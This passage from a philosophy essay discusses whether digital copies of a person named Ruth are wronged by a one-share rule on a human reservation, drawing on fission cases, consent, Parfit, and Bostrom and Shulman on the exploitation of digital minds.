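The copies might complain that a one-share rule makes them poor for something Ruth did. Each has the same moral status as any other person who thinks and feels as they do, and none of them asked to exist. A child with 20 siblings still gets a full place at school and, later, a full vote.

The argument that a poor copy has lost nothing, because it would not have existed without the copying, is weak when the copy is continuous with Ruth. Briggs and Nolan imagine a machine that divides a dying patient into two people, each in chronic pain and with a life a little more than half as good as before. They argue that both people are worse off than if the machine had stayed off, since each would plausibly have been the one undivided patient. Anyone who maximises total welfare must nevertheless keep dividing patients until their lives are barely worth living.

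Such cases cause trouble for person-affecting theories, which base morality mainly on how things go for particular people. Thornley argues in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that these theories either face the same problems as their impersonal rivals once people can divide, or are less person-affecting than they seem.

A better reply starts from the fact that the copies have a claim on the human reservation only because they continue the mind of Ruth, who held a share. But Ruth also decided to make the copies, and knew what each would get. Each copy remembers weighing that decision and agreeing to it. If a copy says it should inherit Ruth's share because it is Ruth, it can't consistently disown her decision. A copy that regrets the decision is like a man of 70 who regrets spending his savings at 30.

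This reply is strong on the day Ruth is copied, when the copy shares all her reasons, but it weakens as the copy changes. Parfit thought that people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, so even the man of 70 may have a real complaint. The reply fails entirely for stolen copies, because the original did not agree to anything.

Sincere consent can still lead to exploitation. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, because employers would pay for that compliance. Every copy would remember agreeing. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that a digital mind facing early erasure could have an especially strong claim to help, because it could otherwise live for a very long time.

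The one-share rule limits what the copies can take from the human reservation, but it doesn't determine what else they should receive, so it only partly addresses their complaint. If the law required Ruth to fund each copy before she made it, or gave each copy an ordinary digital share, none of them would have to live on $30 a year. They would still have less than she had, but many children of rich parents also have less than their parents did, and the copies could not fairly ask her neighbours to make up the difference.
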